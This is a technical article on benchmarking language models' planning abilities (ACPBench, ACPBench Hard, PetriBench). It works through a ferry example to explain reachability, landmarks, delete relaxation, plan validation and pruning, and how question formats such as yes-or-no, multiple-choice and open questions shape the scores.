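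The average hides large differences between domains. In Floortile, o1-preview's score rises from 20% to 73%, so most of its wrong lists there were merely incomplete. The score doesn't rise in Ferry, Logistics or Grippers. None of the 23 wrong answers there earned any credit, which suggests that they contained impossible actions. The score in Grippers is zero on both measures, which is odd because Wang and colleagues found that o1-preview wrote valid plans for 90% of their Grippers problems. The two tests used different prompts, so the wording or the answer format may explain the difference.

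A developer can also avoid relying on the model's list. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that search methods that use a language model to propose steps, such as Tree of Thoughts, are neither sound nor complete. In SimPlan, a system by Hirsch and colleagues, a conventional planning tool supplies the current state and the applicable actions, and a small language model only ranks the actions. SimPlan did much better than earlier planners built on language models, although Depots and Blocksworld remained difficult.

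In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write Python programs that solve any problem in a domain. The programs are provably sound with respect to the PDDL rules, and they solved more competition problems than classical planners within the same time and memory limits.

Both approaches need a formal model of the domain. An agent that has only a prose description must judge which actions are possible, and an exact-match score measures this judgment poorly. Reporting soundness and completeness separately would show whether the agent tends to attempt impossible actions or overlook possible ones. For an agent that acts directly, attempting impossible actions is usually more serious, since a single one can end the run.

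## What can ever become true, and what must

Reachability, action reachability and landmarks, unlike applicability and progression, depend on every state that could follow from the current one, however many actions away.

Let R(s) be the set of all states that some executable sequence leads to from state *s*, including *s* itself.

- A fact is *reachable* from *s* if at least one state in R(s) contains it.
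- An action *a* is *reachable* from *s* if all its preconditions hold together in at least one of these states, so that pre(a) ⊆ t for some t ∈ R(s).
- A fact is a *landmark* if every valid plan from *s* passes through a state that contains it.

Depending on the question, ACPBench Hard asks a model to name one fact that can never become true, one action that can never be taken, or one landmark, which is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. The correct answer is "None" if there isn't one. Facts that are true at the start or part of the goal are trivially landmarks, so Kokel and colleagues give no credit for them.

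### The ferry's possible futures

In the ferry problem, going through the 16 reachable states answers all three questions.

All nine changeable facts are reachable, so the answer to the reachability question is "None", as it is for a sample question with five cars in *ACPBench Hard*. The fact that takes longest to reach, "c0 at l1", needs four actions: debark c1, board c0, sail, debark c0. The PDDL file also contains fixed facts, such as "l0 and l1 are different places". A fact like "l0 and l0 are different places" can never become true, but the prompt doesn't list such facts.

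All ten concrete actions are reachable too, so the answer is again "None", unless sailing from l0 to l0 counts as an action. It does in the benchmark, where sailing from l0 to l0 is the stored answer to a sample question with 20 cars.

Two facts can each be reachable but never true at the same time, such as "ferry empty" and "c0 aboard". Of the 36 pairs that the nine facts form, ten can never be true together. Suppose we add an action, "photograph both cars on deck", which requires c0 and c1 to be aboard. This action can never be applied, even though each of its preconditions is reachable on its own.

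Four facts neither hold at the start nor belong to the goal, and three of them are landmarks:

| Fact | Landmark? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry at l1 | yes | a car can debark at l1 only if the ferry is there |
| c0 aboard | yes | c0 can get to l1 only by debarking from the ferry |
| Ferry empty | yes | c0 can board only an empty ferry |
| c1 at l0 | no | the six-action plan keeps c1 aboard until l1 |

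The reasons for the three landmarks follow a pattern. If all the actions that could make a goal fact true share a precondition that doesn't already hold, that precondition is a landmark. The same step then applies to the precondition, so "c0 at l1" leads to "c0 aboard", and "c0 aboard" to "ferry empty". *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) describes this as the typical reason a fact is a landmark.

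A single valid plan in which a fact never becomes true shows that the fact is not a landmark, but no number of plans can confirm that a fact is one. If a problem has no valid plan, every fact is a landmark by definition, because no valid plan avoids it.

### Why the general case is hard

Larger problems have too many states to go through, and the shortest sequence of actions that makes a fact true can also be extremely long. Suppose a row of switches starts all off. A switch can be turned on only when every switch before it is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. With three switches, getting them all on takes seven actions: 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. With *n* switches it takes 2ⁿ − 1, which is about a million for 20 switches and about 10³⁰ for 100.

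Problems like this belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem, however long the program takes. The switches problem is in this class because storing a single state takes very little memory, even though there are a great many states. A problem is *PSPACE-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in PSPACE, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Most researchers think no such method exists.

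Planning is PSPACE-hard, and the "job done" and helicopter examples showed why reachability and landmarks are no easier. Hoffmann and colleagues proved this for landmarks.

PSPACE-hardness concerns the worst case, and the problems in a benchmark may be much easier. Huang and colleagues used a program based on Fast Downward to check the answers to all 390 ACPBench Hard questions on these three tasks. For each fact or action, the program searched for a sequence that reaches it or a proof that there is none. It didn't list states, because some of the problems have more than 200,000 within eight actions. The program left an item undecided in only one of the 390 questions, an action in the Grid domain that it could not settle in 600 seconds.

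### Ignoring what actions make false

Planners need quick answers, and so did Kokel and colleagues when they built their answer key. The simplified problem they used, in which actions never make anything false, is called *delete relaxation*. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) describes the procedure as a series of layers. Start with the facts that hold now, add the effects of every applicable action, and repeat until nothing new appears. For the ferry this takes four rounds:

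| Round | Actions that become applicable | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | ferry at l0; c1 aboard; c0 at l0 |
| 1 | sail to l1; debark c1 at l0 | ferry at l1; c1 at l0; ferry empty |
| 2 | sail to l0; debark c1 at l1; board c0 at l0; board c1 at l0 | c1 at l1; c0 aboard |
| 3 | debark c0 at l0; debark c0 at l1; board c1 at l1 | c0 at l1 |
| 4 | board c0 at l1 | none |

Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so there can't be many rounds. The version with 20 cars has 63 changeable facts and 23 million reachable states, and the procedure still finishes in four rounds.

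A fact that never appears in the table is certainly unreachable. Any sequence that can be executed in the real problem can also be executed in the simplified one, because the simplified set of facts always contains the real state. If c0 could not board, for instance, the rounds would stop at seven facts, without "c0 aboard" or "c0 at l1", which would prove that the goal is impossible. For the same reason, as *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) points out, a planner that relies on the method never mistakes a solvable state for a dead end.

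However, a fact may appear in the table and still be unreachable in reality. After round 2, the simplified ferry is empty and also has both cars aboard, so the photograph would seem possible.

Planners also use the simplified problem to estimate the distance to the goal. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) credits this technique with the best running times of its day, on problems far larger than earlier general-purpose planners could handle. The estimate can be far too low, as with the row of 20 switches, where it is 20 actions but the true distance is over a million. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard even for the simplified problem, so planners usually use a reasonably short one.

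### Facts that exclude each other

A program can rule out the photograph without visiting any states, by proving that the two cars can never be aboard together. Exactly one of the three facts "ferry empty", "c0 aboard" and "c1 aboard" holds at the start. Boarding a car requires "ferry empty", makes it false and makes one of the other two true. Debarking does the opposite, and sailing affects none of the three. So exactly one of them always holds.

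Planning researchers call such a set a *mutual exclusion group*, or mutex group. The ferry problem has three more, one for the ferry's two positions and one for each car, which can be at l0, at l1 or aboard. These four groups account for all ten impossible pairs. With 20 cars the argument is the same, except that the first group has 21 facts.

For the original ACPBench, Kokel and colleagues drew unreachable facts from delete relaxation, mutual exclusion, and fixed facts that are false at the start, such as "c0 is a location". They didn't use the third source for unreachable actions because it produced nonsense, such as boarding "car l0" at "location c1". Instead they added actions from the wrong domain, such as driving from l0 to l1.

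### Testing for a landmark

When a model names a fact that is on neither of the stored lists, the grading program has to determine whether it is a landmark. Kokel and colleagues do this by changing the problem so that making the fact true ruins the goal. For "c0 aboard" the steps are:

1. Add a new fact, "c0 has never boarded", which is true at the start.
2. Change every action that makes "c0 aboard" true so that it also makes the new fact false. No action makes it true again.
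3. Add the new fact to the goal.
4. Run a planner on the changed problem.

Both cars must now end up at l1 without c0 ever boarding. This is impossible, so the planner finds no plan, and "c0 aboard" is a landmark. For "c1 at l0", the new fact would be "c1 has never stood at l0". The six-action plan still works in the changed problem, so "c1 at l0" is not a landmark.

The planner can take a long time to show that no plan exists, but delete relaxation often gives a quick proof. A fact is a landmark if the goal stays out of reach after a program removes every action that makes the fact true, even if nothing ever becomes false. The broken-down car example proves in this way that "c0 aboard" is a landmark. Removing both debarking actions for c0 and both for c1 proves the same for "ferry empty", and removing the trip to l1 proves it for "ferry at l1".

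Huang and colleagues used a slightly different check. They kept the actions but removed the fact from their effects, then tested whether the goal was still reachable. This check can miss landmarks. Suppose the only goal is to have c1 at l1. Every valid plan ends by debarking c1, which also leaves the ferry empty, so "ferry empty" is a landmark. But debarking c1 still achieves the goal after "ferry empty" is removed from the effects, so the check doesn't identify it as a landmark. Any fact the check does identify is a landmark, provided that the original problem has a solution, which they also tested. With this check, they found a fact in the Grid domain that is a landmark even though the benchmark lists it as a non-landmark.

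### Scores on the open questions

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ACPBench Hard, from the same two sources as the applicability and progression scores. As before, the 2026 models were allowed much longer answers.

| Model | Released | Reachability | Action reachability | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 32% | 1% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 66% | 12% | 56% |
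| DeepSeek R1 | early 2025 | 24% | 1% | 20% |
| GPT OSS 120B | August 2025 | 68% | 13% | 49% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2026 | 46.9% | 7.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 56.9% | 6.9% | 53.8% |

When the two 2026 models could analyse their failures and try again, Qwen3.5-27B reached 63.1% on reachability and 65.4% on landmarks, and Gemma-4-12B reached 50.8% and 66.2%. Both models stayed below 9% on action reachability. Huang and colleagues concluded that these three tasks draw on a separate ability. They tested this claim partly by giving models the reachable facts and actions.

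Of the eight tasks, nearly every model does worst on action reachability. Kokel and colleagues attribute this to the extra reasoning it requires about an action's preconditions. That is probably part of the reason, but the right answers suggest that the task measures this reasoning badly. Of o1-preview's 130 answers, 16 were right. Nine of those were "None", four named stacking a block on itself or unstacking it from itself, and only three named some other impossible action. All eight of o1-mini's right answers were "None", and five of DeepSeek V3's six named stacking a block on itself or unstacking it from itself. A program that always answered "None" would score at least 6.9%, the same as Qwen3.5-27B.

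In the sample question with 20 cars, the only impossible actions are sailing from l0 to l0 and from l1 to l1. The prose describes sailing as travelling from one location to another but never states as a rule that the two must differ. A careful reader might answer "None" because they don't count staying put as an action, and would then score zero. But clearer rules are not enough by themselves. When DeepSeek V3 received the PDDL files instead of prose, its score rose only from 5% to 7%.

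PDDL did not help DeepSeek V3 much with reachability either (32% with prose, 33% with PDDL), but its landmark score rose from 12% to 21%. This suggests that some of its landmark mistakes came from the prose wording. Landmark questions vary in how hard they are to guess. In one sample question with ten cars, four of the 19 non-trivial facts are landmarks, so choosing one of these facts at random would be right 21% of the time. Some problems have only trivial landmarks, which o1-preview identified in six Swap and two Satellite problems.

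Huang and colleagues describe a Logistics problem in which a model keeping notes in files had to name an action that can never become applicable. One correct answer was unloading a parcel from the aeroplane at a place without an airport. The model chose a flight between two airports that was already possible. It had the rule that aeroplanes fly only between airports, but it inferred which places were airports from where the aeroplane was. Its notes included a reminder to check whether any other place could be an airport, but it answered without doing so. Checking whether the chosen action was already applicable would have caught the mistake.

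### Newer models on a related task

For stronger models, the closest evidence again comes from PetriBench, which includes a task much like action reachability. Koussios and colleagues gave models a Petri net and asked whether a particular transition could ever fire. Half of the transitions could, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers made a transition impossible by having it require counters in two places that can never hold counters at the same time. The photograph of the two cars is impossible for the same reason, and delete relaxation would not detect this kind of impossibility.

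In results from September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99.5% of the easy questions and 91% of the hard ones correctly at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% and 90.5%. The nets in the hard questions averaged 246 places and 622 transitions. Koussios and colleagues also checked that simple statistics, such as the number of places and counters, barely helped predict the answer.

Few other models came close. On the hard questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64%, Grok 4.6 58.5% and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 46.5%. Reasoning time made a large difference, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 55% at its medium reasoning setting. So by late 2026 the best models could recognise most impossible steps in large problems if they reasoned for long enough. But judging a given step is easier than finding an impossible one among hundreds, so these scores don't show how the same models would do on the open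 questions in ACPBench Hard.

### Does a planning agent need these skills?

An agent can solve many problems without working out what can or must become true, as the four-line ferry rule does. A program that searches forward from the starting state builds each new state from one it has already reached, so it never generates an unreachable state and doesn't need to recognise one. In ACPBench Hard, o1-preview named a useful next action in 80% of cases, but when asked for an action that could never become possible, it succeeded in only 12%.

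Kokel and colleagues defend the tasks mainly on grounds of efficiency. An agent that recognises an unreachable subgoal early avoids wasted exploration, and one that identifies landmarks can break a long task into parts without missing a necessary step. Research on classical planners supports this. *FONDANT* (2026) includes a proof that its planner, which handles actions with uncertain outcomes, can skip states that violate a mutual exclusion group without affecting correctness. These states are unreachable, so exploring them only wastes time.

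Landmarks also speed up planning, though sometimes with worse plans. Hoffmann and colleagues used them as intermediate goals for existing planners in eight domains. Two versions of the planner FF became faster in all eight, sometimes dramatically, and another planner, LPG, became faster in about half. The plans were usually slightly longer. In the ferry example, an agent that takes "ferry empty" as its first subgoal can achieve it at once by debarking c1 at l0, but then needs eight actions in total instead of six. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a way to reduce this risk. LAMA keeps searching for the original goal and uses landmarks only to estimate how promising each state is.

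An agent does need to reason about reachability in two situations. One is a task with no solution, such as those that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' models recognised only 9% of the time. To be confident that no plan exists, an agent must either exhaust the possibilities or find an argument like those above. Landmarks don't help, because every fact is a landmark when there is no plan.

The other is a domain where some actions can't be undone, such as Sokoban. An agent acting directly in Sokoban has to recognise that a push would make the puzzle unsolvable before making it. PetriBench includes a similar question about whether a transition that is possible now could become permanently impossible. Claude Opus 5 answered 92.5% of the hard questions of this kind correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 91%, both at their highest settings.

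In ACPBench Hard, a model can earn credit by naming any impossible action, including ones no agent would attempt, such as stacking a block on itself. A more useful test would give the model a state and an action it might take, and ask whether the goal would still be reachable afterwards. A planner could check the answers, as it does now.

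## Checking a plan, pruning it and choosing the next action

The three remaining tasks in ACPBench Hard concern plans as a whole. In validation, the model checks a sequence of actions. In justification, it removes unnecessary actions from a plan. In the next-action task, it names an action that shortens the distance to the goal.

### Four verdicts on a sequence

In the original ACPBench's multiple-choice version of validation, the model reads a state, a goal and a sequence of actions, then picks one of four verdicts. The table gives a ferry example of each verdict and shows how Kokel and colleagues made such sequences from valid plans.

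| Verdict | Ferry example | How they made it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | sail to l1, drive from l1 to l0 | swap one action for a kind that the domain doesn't have |
| Not executable | sail to l1, debark c1, board c0 at l0 | swap one action for an inapplicable one and cut off the rest |
| Executable, goal missed | sail to l1, debark c1, sail to l0 | replace the end of the plan with random applicable actions |
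| Valid plan | the six-action plan | leave the plan alone |

The wording of the options may confuse a model. Kokel and colleagues use "valid" to mean "well formed", so the right answer is "not valid" for a malformed sequence and "not applicable" for a sequence with an impossible action. In the usual sense of the word, a sequence with an impossible action isn't valid either, so two options are true if a model reads "valid" that way. This may explain some of the low scores. In 2024 the best model, o1-preview, scored 63% with solved examples in the prompt and 71% without them, while guessing would score 25%.

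### Naming the first impossible action

In the open version, the model must give the position of the first inapplicable action. Kokel and colleagues put one into every sequence, so the task doesn't test whether the model can tell if a sequence is faulty. The task also includes no sequences that are executable but miss the goal.

The table shows their scores for all three plan tasks.

| Model | Released | Validation | Justification | Next action |
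|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 48% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 62% | 54% | 55% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 78% | 44% | 64% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 26% | 46% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 56% | 65% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 | early 2025 | 53% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT OSS 120B | August 2025 | 70% | 5% | 78% |

Oddly, o1-preview scored 26% on validation, far below the 78% of the smaller o1-mini. It did better than o1-mini in the multiple-choice version, where positions don't matter. Kokel and colleagues found that 86% of o1-preview's wrong validation answers were off by exactly one position. If those answers counted as right, its score would be about 90%.

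The numbering probably explains part of this. The benchmark counts positions from zero, so the stored answer for a faulty fifth action is 4. The question doesn't mention this convention, so a model has to infer it from the rest of the prompt, which includes two solved examples. But a model that counted from one would always answer one too high, and o1-preview erred in both directions. Its low answers need another explanation, such as a miscount. Asking the model to quote the action as well as give its position would separate counting errors from reasoning errors.

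Most of the smaller models answered 1, 10 or 100 to most questions, which suggests that they weren't tracing the sequence at all.

Small models have since improved a lot, and validation has become easy for them. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues reported scores of 93.1% for both Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B. When the models could analyse their failures and try again, they reached 96.2% and 94.6% respectively.

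These scores are surprisingly high compared with the same models' scores on progression, which were 76% and 78%. Finding a faulty fifth action should involve working out the results of the four actions before it. A model that gets 76% of single progression questions right would get four in a row right only about a third of the time.

One reason is that progression questions require a complete list of changes, whereas validation requires finding only the one fact that the faulty action lacks. Another is that a randomly swapped action often looks out of place. In the sample ferry question, the ferry boards c2 at l0, sails to l1 and then boards c2 again, so a reader can see the mistake by following c2 alone. A high validation score is therefore weaker evidence of careful state tracking than it appears.

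Huang and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-27B write a Python program to work out the answers, and its validation score fell from 93% to 55%. On the tasks where they categorized the failures, most came from programs that described or explored the problem incorrectly. A program that checks plans needs a correct description of the domain, and here the language model had to write that description too.

### A needed action can still be part of a detour

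An action or group of actions is redundant if the plan stays valid without it. The last action in the seven-action ferry plan, an empty trip back to l0, is redundant.

Some actions are redundant only as a group. Suppose a plan begins by debarking c1 at l0 and boarding it again, then continues with the six optimal actions. We can remove both of the first two actions but not just one, because the boarding is impossible without the debarking, and if we remove only the boarding, c1 stays at l0 and can't debark at l1. *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (Fink and Yang, 1993) gives the example of filling a cup with water, emptying it, filling it again and putting it in the microwave.

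Fink and Yang call a plan *well-justified* if removing any single action would break it, and *perfectly justified* if removing any group of actions would also break it. The cup plan is well-justified but not perfectly justified.

Even a perfectly justified plan can be longer than necessary. One example is the eight-action ferry plan that takes c0 across first: debark c1 at l0, board c0, sail, debark c0, sail back, board c1, sail, debark c1. It is two actions longer than the optimal plan, yet no actions can be removed from it without making it invalid. The only two shorter valid plans have six and seven actions, and in both the ferry unloads c1 at l1 and then fetches c0. The eight-action plan unloads c1 at l1 in its last step, so deleting actions cannot turn it into either of them.

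Conversely, an optimal plan is always perfectly justified, because if any actions could be deleted without making it invalid, the result would be a shorter valid plan. Pruning can remove unnecessary actions from a plan, but it can't correct a poor choice of route. Getting from eight actions to six requires sending the cars across in a different order.

### Cheap and expensive pruning

To test whether an action can be removed from a plan, a program deletes it and runs a validator on the remaining actions. Pairs of consecutive actions can be tested the same way. A plan with *n* actions has *n* single actions and *n* − 1 consecutive pairs, so the 78-action plan for 20 cars needs 155 validator runs.

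Testing only single actions and pairs misses larger redundant groups. Suppose the ferry serves a third place, l2, and a plan begins by sailing it empty from l0 to l1, then to l2, then back to l0, where it boards a car. All three trips are redundant, but deleting one, or two neighbouring ones, makes a later action impossible. To be sure that a plan has no redundant group, a program may have to consider every subset of its actions, and a 78-action plan has about 3 × 10²³ subsets. Fink and Yang state that finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-hard.

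They also describe a fast method that finds many of the larger groups:

1. Delete one action.
2. Delete every later action that has now become inapplicable, and repeat until all the remaining actions are applicable.
3. If the remaining plan still reaches the goal, keep it. Otherwise restore the deleted actions and try the next one.

This works well on the empty tour. Deleting the trip to l1 makes the trip from l1 to l2 impossible, and deleting that trip makes the one from l2 to l0 impossible. All three trips are removed, and the plan still works.

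The method can settle for a poor result, however. An example in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) amounts to a plan for lighting three lamps:

| Action | Needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamps 1 and 2 off | lamps 1 and 2 on |
| 2 | lamps 1 and 2 on | lamps 1 and 2 off |
| 3 | lamp 1 off | lamp 1 on |
| 4 | lamp 3 off | lamp 3 on |
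| 5 | lamp 2 off | lamp 2 on |

If the fast method starts by deleting action 1, it also deletes action 2, and the last three actions light the lamps one at a time. No more actions can then be deleted. But actions 1 and 4 alone would have lit all three lamps.

Salerno and colleagues find the pruned plan with the lowest total action cost by turning pruning into a new planning problem and solving it optimally. Pruning matters because planners built for speed can produce plans with many redundant actions. In the most extreme cases they cite, 50% of the actions in one planner's plans for the Data Network domain were redundant, as were 55% of another's in the Hiking domain. For an agent that works with software tools, each redundant action may be a call that wastes time or money.

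### Scores on pruning

In ACPBench Hard, the model receives a plan and must rewrite it without one redundant action or one redundant pair of consecutive actions. Kokel and colleagues made sure that every plan contains such an action or pair, adding one where necessary. This design keeps the questions computationally easy to create and grade. The grader accepts any valid plan that results from deleting actions, so a model can also score by removing more than required. In one sample question, a 13-action ferry plan has six unnecessary actions, and an answer that removes all six is correct.

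DeepSeek V3 scored best with 65%, ahead of every reasoning model. Llama 3.1 405B came second with 59%. DeepSeek V3 reached 74% when it received the PDDL files instead of prose.

In several cases, Llama scored zero for a valid plan that was shorter than the original but used other actions or another order. These answers score zero because the task tests whether the model recognises wasted actions in the plan it is given. In the ferry problem, for example, a model given the eight-action plan with a pointless round trip added at the end would score zero if it answered with the optimal six-action plan.

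Reasoning models may have done this more often, since they have more room to think and can solve the problem from scratch, but Kokel and colleagues don't give figures on this. Their limit on answer length may also have hurt reasoning models, because the answer is a whole plan.

The 2026 results also suggest that the test conditions affected the scores. Huang and colleagues allowed much longer answers, and justification was the easiest of the eight tasks across the 11 open models they tested. GPT OSS 120B had scored 5% on justification in an earlier study, so better models alone are unlikely to explain why the task became close to trivial.

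### Naming an action that shortens the distance

An answer to a next-action question is right if the action is applicable in the current state *s* and leads to a state *s′* that is one step closer to the goal:

h\*(s) − h\*(s′) = 1

At the start of the ferry problem, sailing to l1 reduces the distance to the goal from 6 to 5, while debarking c1 at l0 increases it to 7. A model that answers correctly in each new state produces an optimal plan, so it could plan without using any of the other seven skills as separate steps.

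Counting any action that starts a valid plan as correct would be too loose. Every ferry action can be undone, so every applicable action starts some valid plan, even debarking c1 at l0. An agent could then board and debark the same car forever and be marked correct each time.

The strict definition can reject sensible answers, though. In one sample question, the ferry is empty at l1, c3 has to go from l1 to l0, and c0 has to go from l0 to l1. The goal is six actions away. The only right answer is to board c3, because then the ferry carries a car in both directions. Sailing to l0 to fetch c0 leaves the goal six actions away, so it scores zero. Yet many people would say that fetching c0 fits the question's wording, "the next action that takes us towards the goal".

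A model can thus plan reliably and still fail some next-action questions. In Cheng and Ling's sliding puzzles, the strongest models of 2026 reached the goal every time, but at most 27% of any model's solutions were the shortest possible. Every longer solution includes at least one move that did not bring the puzzle closer to the goal. A high next-action score is good evidence that a model can plan on problems of that size, but a model with a moderate score may only be taking more moves than necessary.

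### How good is 80%?

The best score is o1-preview's 80%, followed by GPT OSS 120B with 78%. Kokel and colleagues calculated that a random choice among the applicable actions would be right 24% of the time, averaged over the 13 domains. The small and medium-sized models scored between 17% and 25%, so they did no better than random choice, although they weren't given the list of applicable actions.

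The random figure ranges from 3% in Alfworld to 49% in Visitall, where a robot has to visit the squares of a grid, so o1-preview's 90% in Alfworld is much more impressive than its 80% in Visitall. It scored at least 80% in every domain except Grippers, where it scored 10% and no model scored above 30%.

The Grippers result is hard to believe because o1-preview wrote optimal plans for 70% of the Grippers problems in Wang and colleagues' tests, and the first action of an optimal plan is always a correct answer to a next-action question. The most likely explanation, as with the model's zero on applicability in Grippers, is something in the benchmark's wording or answer format.

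An 80% score is more useful to an agent when its mistakes are reversible. Suppose an agent in the ferry problem picks a right action 80% of the time in every state and otherwise takes a possible but wrong one. It has a 26% chance of getting all six actions right in a row. But it can undo a wrong action, so it still delivers both cars after about ten actions on average. In Sokoban, a single wrong push could make the puzzle unsolvable.

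### Accuracy and distance to the goal

A next-action question should get harder as the goal gets further away, because the model has to look further ahead. Kokel and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek V3 on a larger set of questions. Accuracy generally fell with distance, but in some domains, including Ferry and Satellite, it rose again at larger distances. They add that random guessing succeeds on average only 19% of the time in Ferry and 4% in Satellite.

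Those averages may hide the explanation, because the chance of guessing right can change with distance. Suppose 20 cars and an empty ferry are at l0. If only two cars have to cross, the distance is 7, and 2 of the 21 applicable actions are right. If all 20 have to cross, the distance is 79, but 20 of the 21 actions are right, since the ferry may take any car first.

Distance is also an unreliable measure of difficulty for whole plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that long plans in their Gripper tasks repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans can require careful reasoning about goals that interfere with each other. A fairer test of looking ahead would compare questions at different distances that have the same share of right answers.

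### Models that review their own plans

Kokel and colleagues include validation because many agent designs have a language model review and revise its own work. A model that finds 93% of planted errors may not be as good at finding its own, because the two kinds of error differ.

A planted error is a random substitution, whereas a model's own error usually comes from a misunderstanding. For example, a model may leave out the step of debarking c1 because it assumes that c1 got off when the ferry reached l1. If it makes the same assumption when it reviews the plan, it will again accept boarding c0 as valid. *StepBench* (2026), a benchmark of real-world procedures, tests plan checking alongside plan writing and cites earlier findings that language models can struggle to identify errors in their own output.

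Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 models candidate answers to the benchmark's questions and asked whether each was right. The models' verdicts were correct only 50% of the time, while a linear probe of their internal activity was correct 66% of the time. The gap was largest on progression, where the probe reached 88%, and in 45% of cases the probe was right and the model's verdict wrong. So the models' internal activity often contained information that their verdicts did not reflect. These averages include models as small as 0.8 billion parameters, and stronger models may judge much better.

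A reviewer can also reject valid plans. Open validation doesn't measure how often this happens, because every sequence in it is faulty. Suppose a model reviews its own plans, half of which are valid, and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones. If it catches 93% of the faulty plans, about 93% of the plans that pass are valid. If it catches only half of them, because it repeats the misunderstandings it had when planning, about 64% are. That is better than the 50% it would get without review, but far below what the benchmark score suggests.

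## Yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions

A model's score for a skill depends heavily on the form of the question. ACPBench uses yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice questions with four options, and ACPBench Hard uses open questions. Random guessing gets 50% of the yes-or-no questions right and 25% of the multiple-choice ones. The chance of guessing an open question right depends on the number of possible answers and is usually much lower. For example, if a ferry problem has ten concrete actions and a model includes or leaves out each one at random, it will produce the right list of possible actions once in 1,024 attempts on average.

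A simple formula roughly corrects for guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, where *g* is the guessing rate. A score of 75% therefore implies *k* = 50% on yes-or-no questions but 67% on multiple-choice questions with four options. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but models' mistakes are often more systematic.

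### One misunderstanding, three scores

Suppose a model knows every rule of the ferry problem except that boarding requires an empty ferry. At the start, c1 is aboard and c0 is on the shore at l0. The missing rule changes the model's verdict on only one of the ten actions, boarding c0 at l0. If a test draws its right and wrong answers at random, as ACPBench does, the model's expected score is different in each form:

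| Form | Question | Guessing rate | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Is this action possible now? | 50% | 94% |
| Multiple-choice | Which of these four actions is possible now? | 25% | 81% |
| Open | Which actions are possible now? | 0.1% | 0% |

Half of the yes-or-no questions are about one of the two possible actions, and the model gets all of those right. The other half are about one of the eight impossible actions, and the model gets only boarding c0 wrong, so it is wrong on 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 of all questions. In the multiple-choice form, boarding c0 is among the three wrong options in 3/8 of the questions. The model then considers two options possible and picks the wrong one half the time, so it is wrong on 3/16 of the questions. In the open form, the model adds boarding c0 to its list every time.

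The 94% makes a missing rule look like an occasional slip, while the 0% makes the model look as if it understood nothing.

### Why options help

A multiple-choice question gives the model possible answers, so it only has to check them. This matters most when few answers are correct. In the sample action-reachability question with 20 cars, only two of the 84 concrete actions are correct. A model choosing among four options, one of them correct, has far less to consider than a model that must find a correct action itself.

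Multiple-choice options also let a model answer correctly despite a mistake. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes models that calculated a badly wrong value and then chose the nearest listed answer, sometimes after writing that their value was not on the list. Similarly, a model that wrongly rules out all four ferry actions still has to pick one, and will sometimes be right.

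Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested whether multiple-choice options help a model because they include the right answer or just because they give it a list. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B factual questions in several languages. It answered 47% correctly without options, 76% when the prompt listed the right answer with three wrong ones, and 42% when the prompt listed only the three wrong ones. The list by itself therefore did not help.

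In other fields, current models still depend on answer choices. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on medical exam questions with and without the choices, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they were removed. The questions in both studies largely require recalling facts, whereas a planning question contains all the information needed to answer it, so the size of the effect may be different in planning.

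### From single judgements to whole lists

A model can score high on yes-or-no questions about applicability and low on open ones, because an open answer is right only if the model judges every candidate action correctly. GPT-4o judges single actions with 97% accuracy. If its errors were independent, it would judge all *n* candidates correctly with probability 0.97ⁿ, which is 74% for ten candidates and 5% for 100. To get 90% of the lists with 100 candidates right, a model would need 99.9% accuracy on each action.

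GPT-4o scored 25% on the open questions, which is what the formula gives for about 45 candidate actions. That number is plausible because the benchmark's problems vary widely in size, but the match does not confirm that mistakes are independent. A model with 97% accuracy on single actions could get 97% of the lists right if all its mistakes fell in the same few states. If they were spread as widely as possible, it would get 70% of the ten-action lists right and none of the 100-action lists.

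The 97% may also be the wrong starting point. Most candidates in a full list are impossible, many of them obviously, so judging them is easier than answering the average yes-or-no question. But a model answering an open question must come up with the candidates itself, and it can leave out one that it would have judged correctly.

### The same skills in all three forms

The table compares GPT-4o's scores from the two benchmarks by Kokel and colleagues with the averages that Huang and colleagues reported in July 2026 for open models of up to 27 billion parameters. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

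| Task | GPT-4o, yes-or-no | GPT-4o, multiple-choice | GPT-4o, open | Open models, yes-or-no | Open models, multiple-choice | Open models, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 97 | 89 | 25 | 82 | 79 | 16 |
| Progression | 95 | 90 | 78 | 85 | 83 | 46 |
| Reachability | 79 | 77 | 32 | 75 | 72 | 29 |
| Action reachability | 58 | 53 | 1 | 63 | 66 | 3 |
| Landmarks | 95 | 79 | 29 | 77 | 77 | 25 |
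| Validation | 62 | 54 | 62 | 71 | 49 | 46 |
| Justification | 88 | 81 | 54 | – | – | – |

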